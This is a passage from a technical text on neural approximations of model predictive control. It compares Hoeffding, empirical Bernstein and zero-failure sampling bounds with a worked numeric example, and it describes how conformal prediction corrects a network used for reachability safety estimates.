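Without such knowledge, the error bound has to come from sampling. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) draws starting states at random, simulates the system from each, and records whether the network's error stays within the prescribed limit along the whole trajectory. It then uses the empirical Bernstein inequality to put a lower bound on the probability that this happens. Alsmeier and colleagues describe an earlier approach that relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the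 outcomes' low variance.

Suppose 10,000 trajectories all pass and the planner wants 99.9999% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees a pass rate of at least 97.4%, and a standard form of the empirical Bernstein inequality guarantees at least 99.66%. When there are no failures, as here, the simple test on fresh samples guarantees at least 99.86%.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which calibrates an error bound on sampled cases, to correct a network that estimates how safe each starting state is. With a chosen confidence, at most a fraction ε of the states still labeled safe after the correction are unsafe. Even if the planner then verifies a plan for every state in the corrected set, the proof covers only the network, so up to that fraction may still be unsafe.
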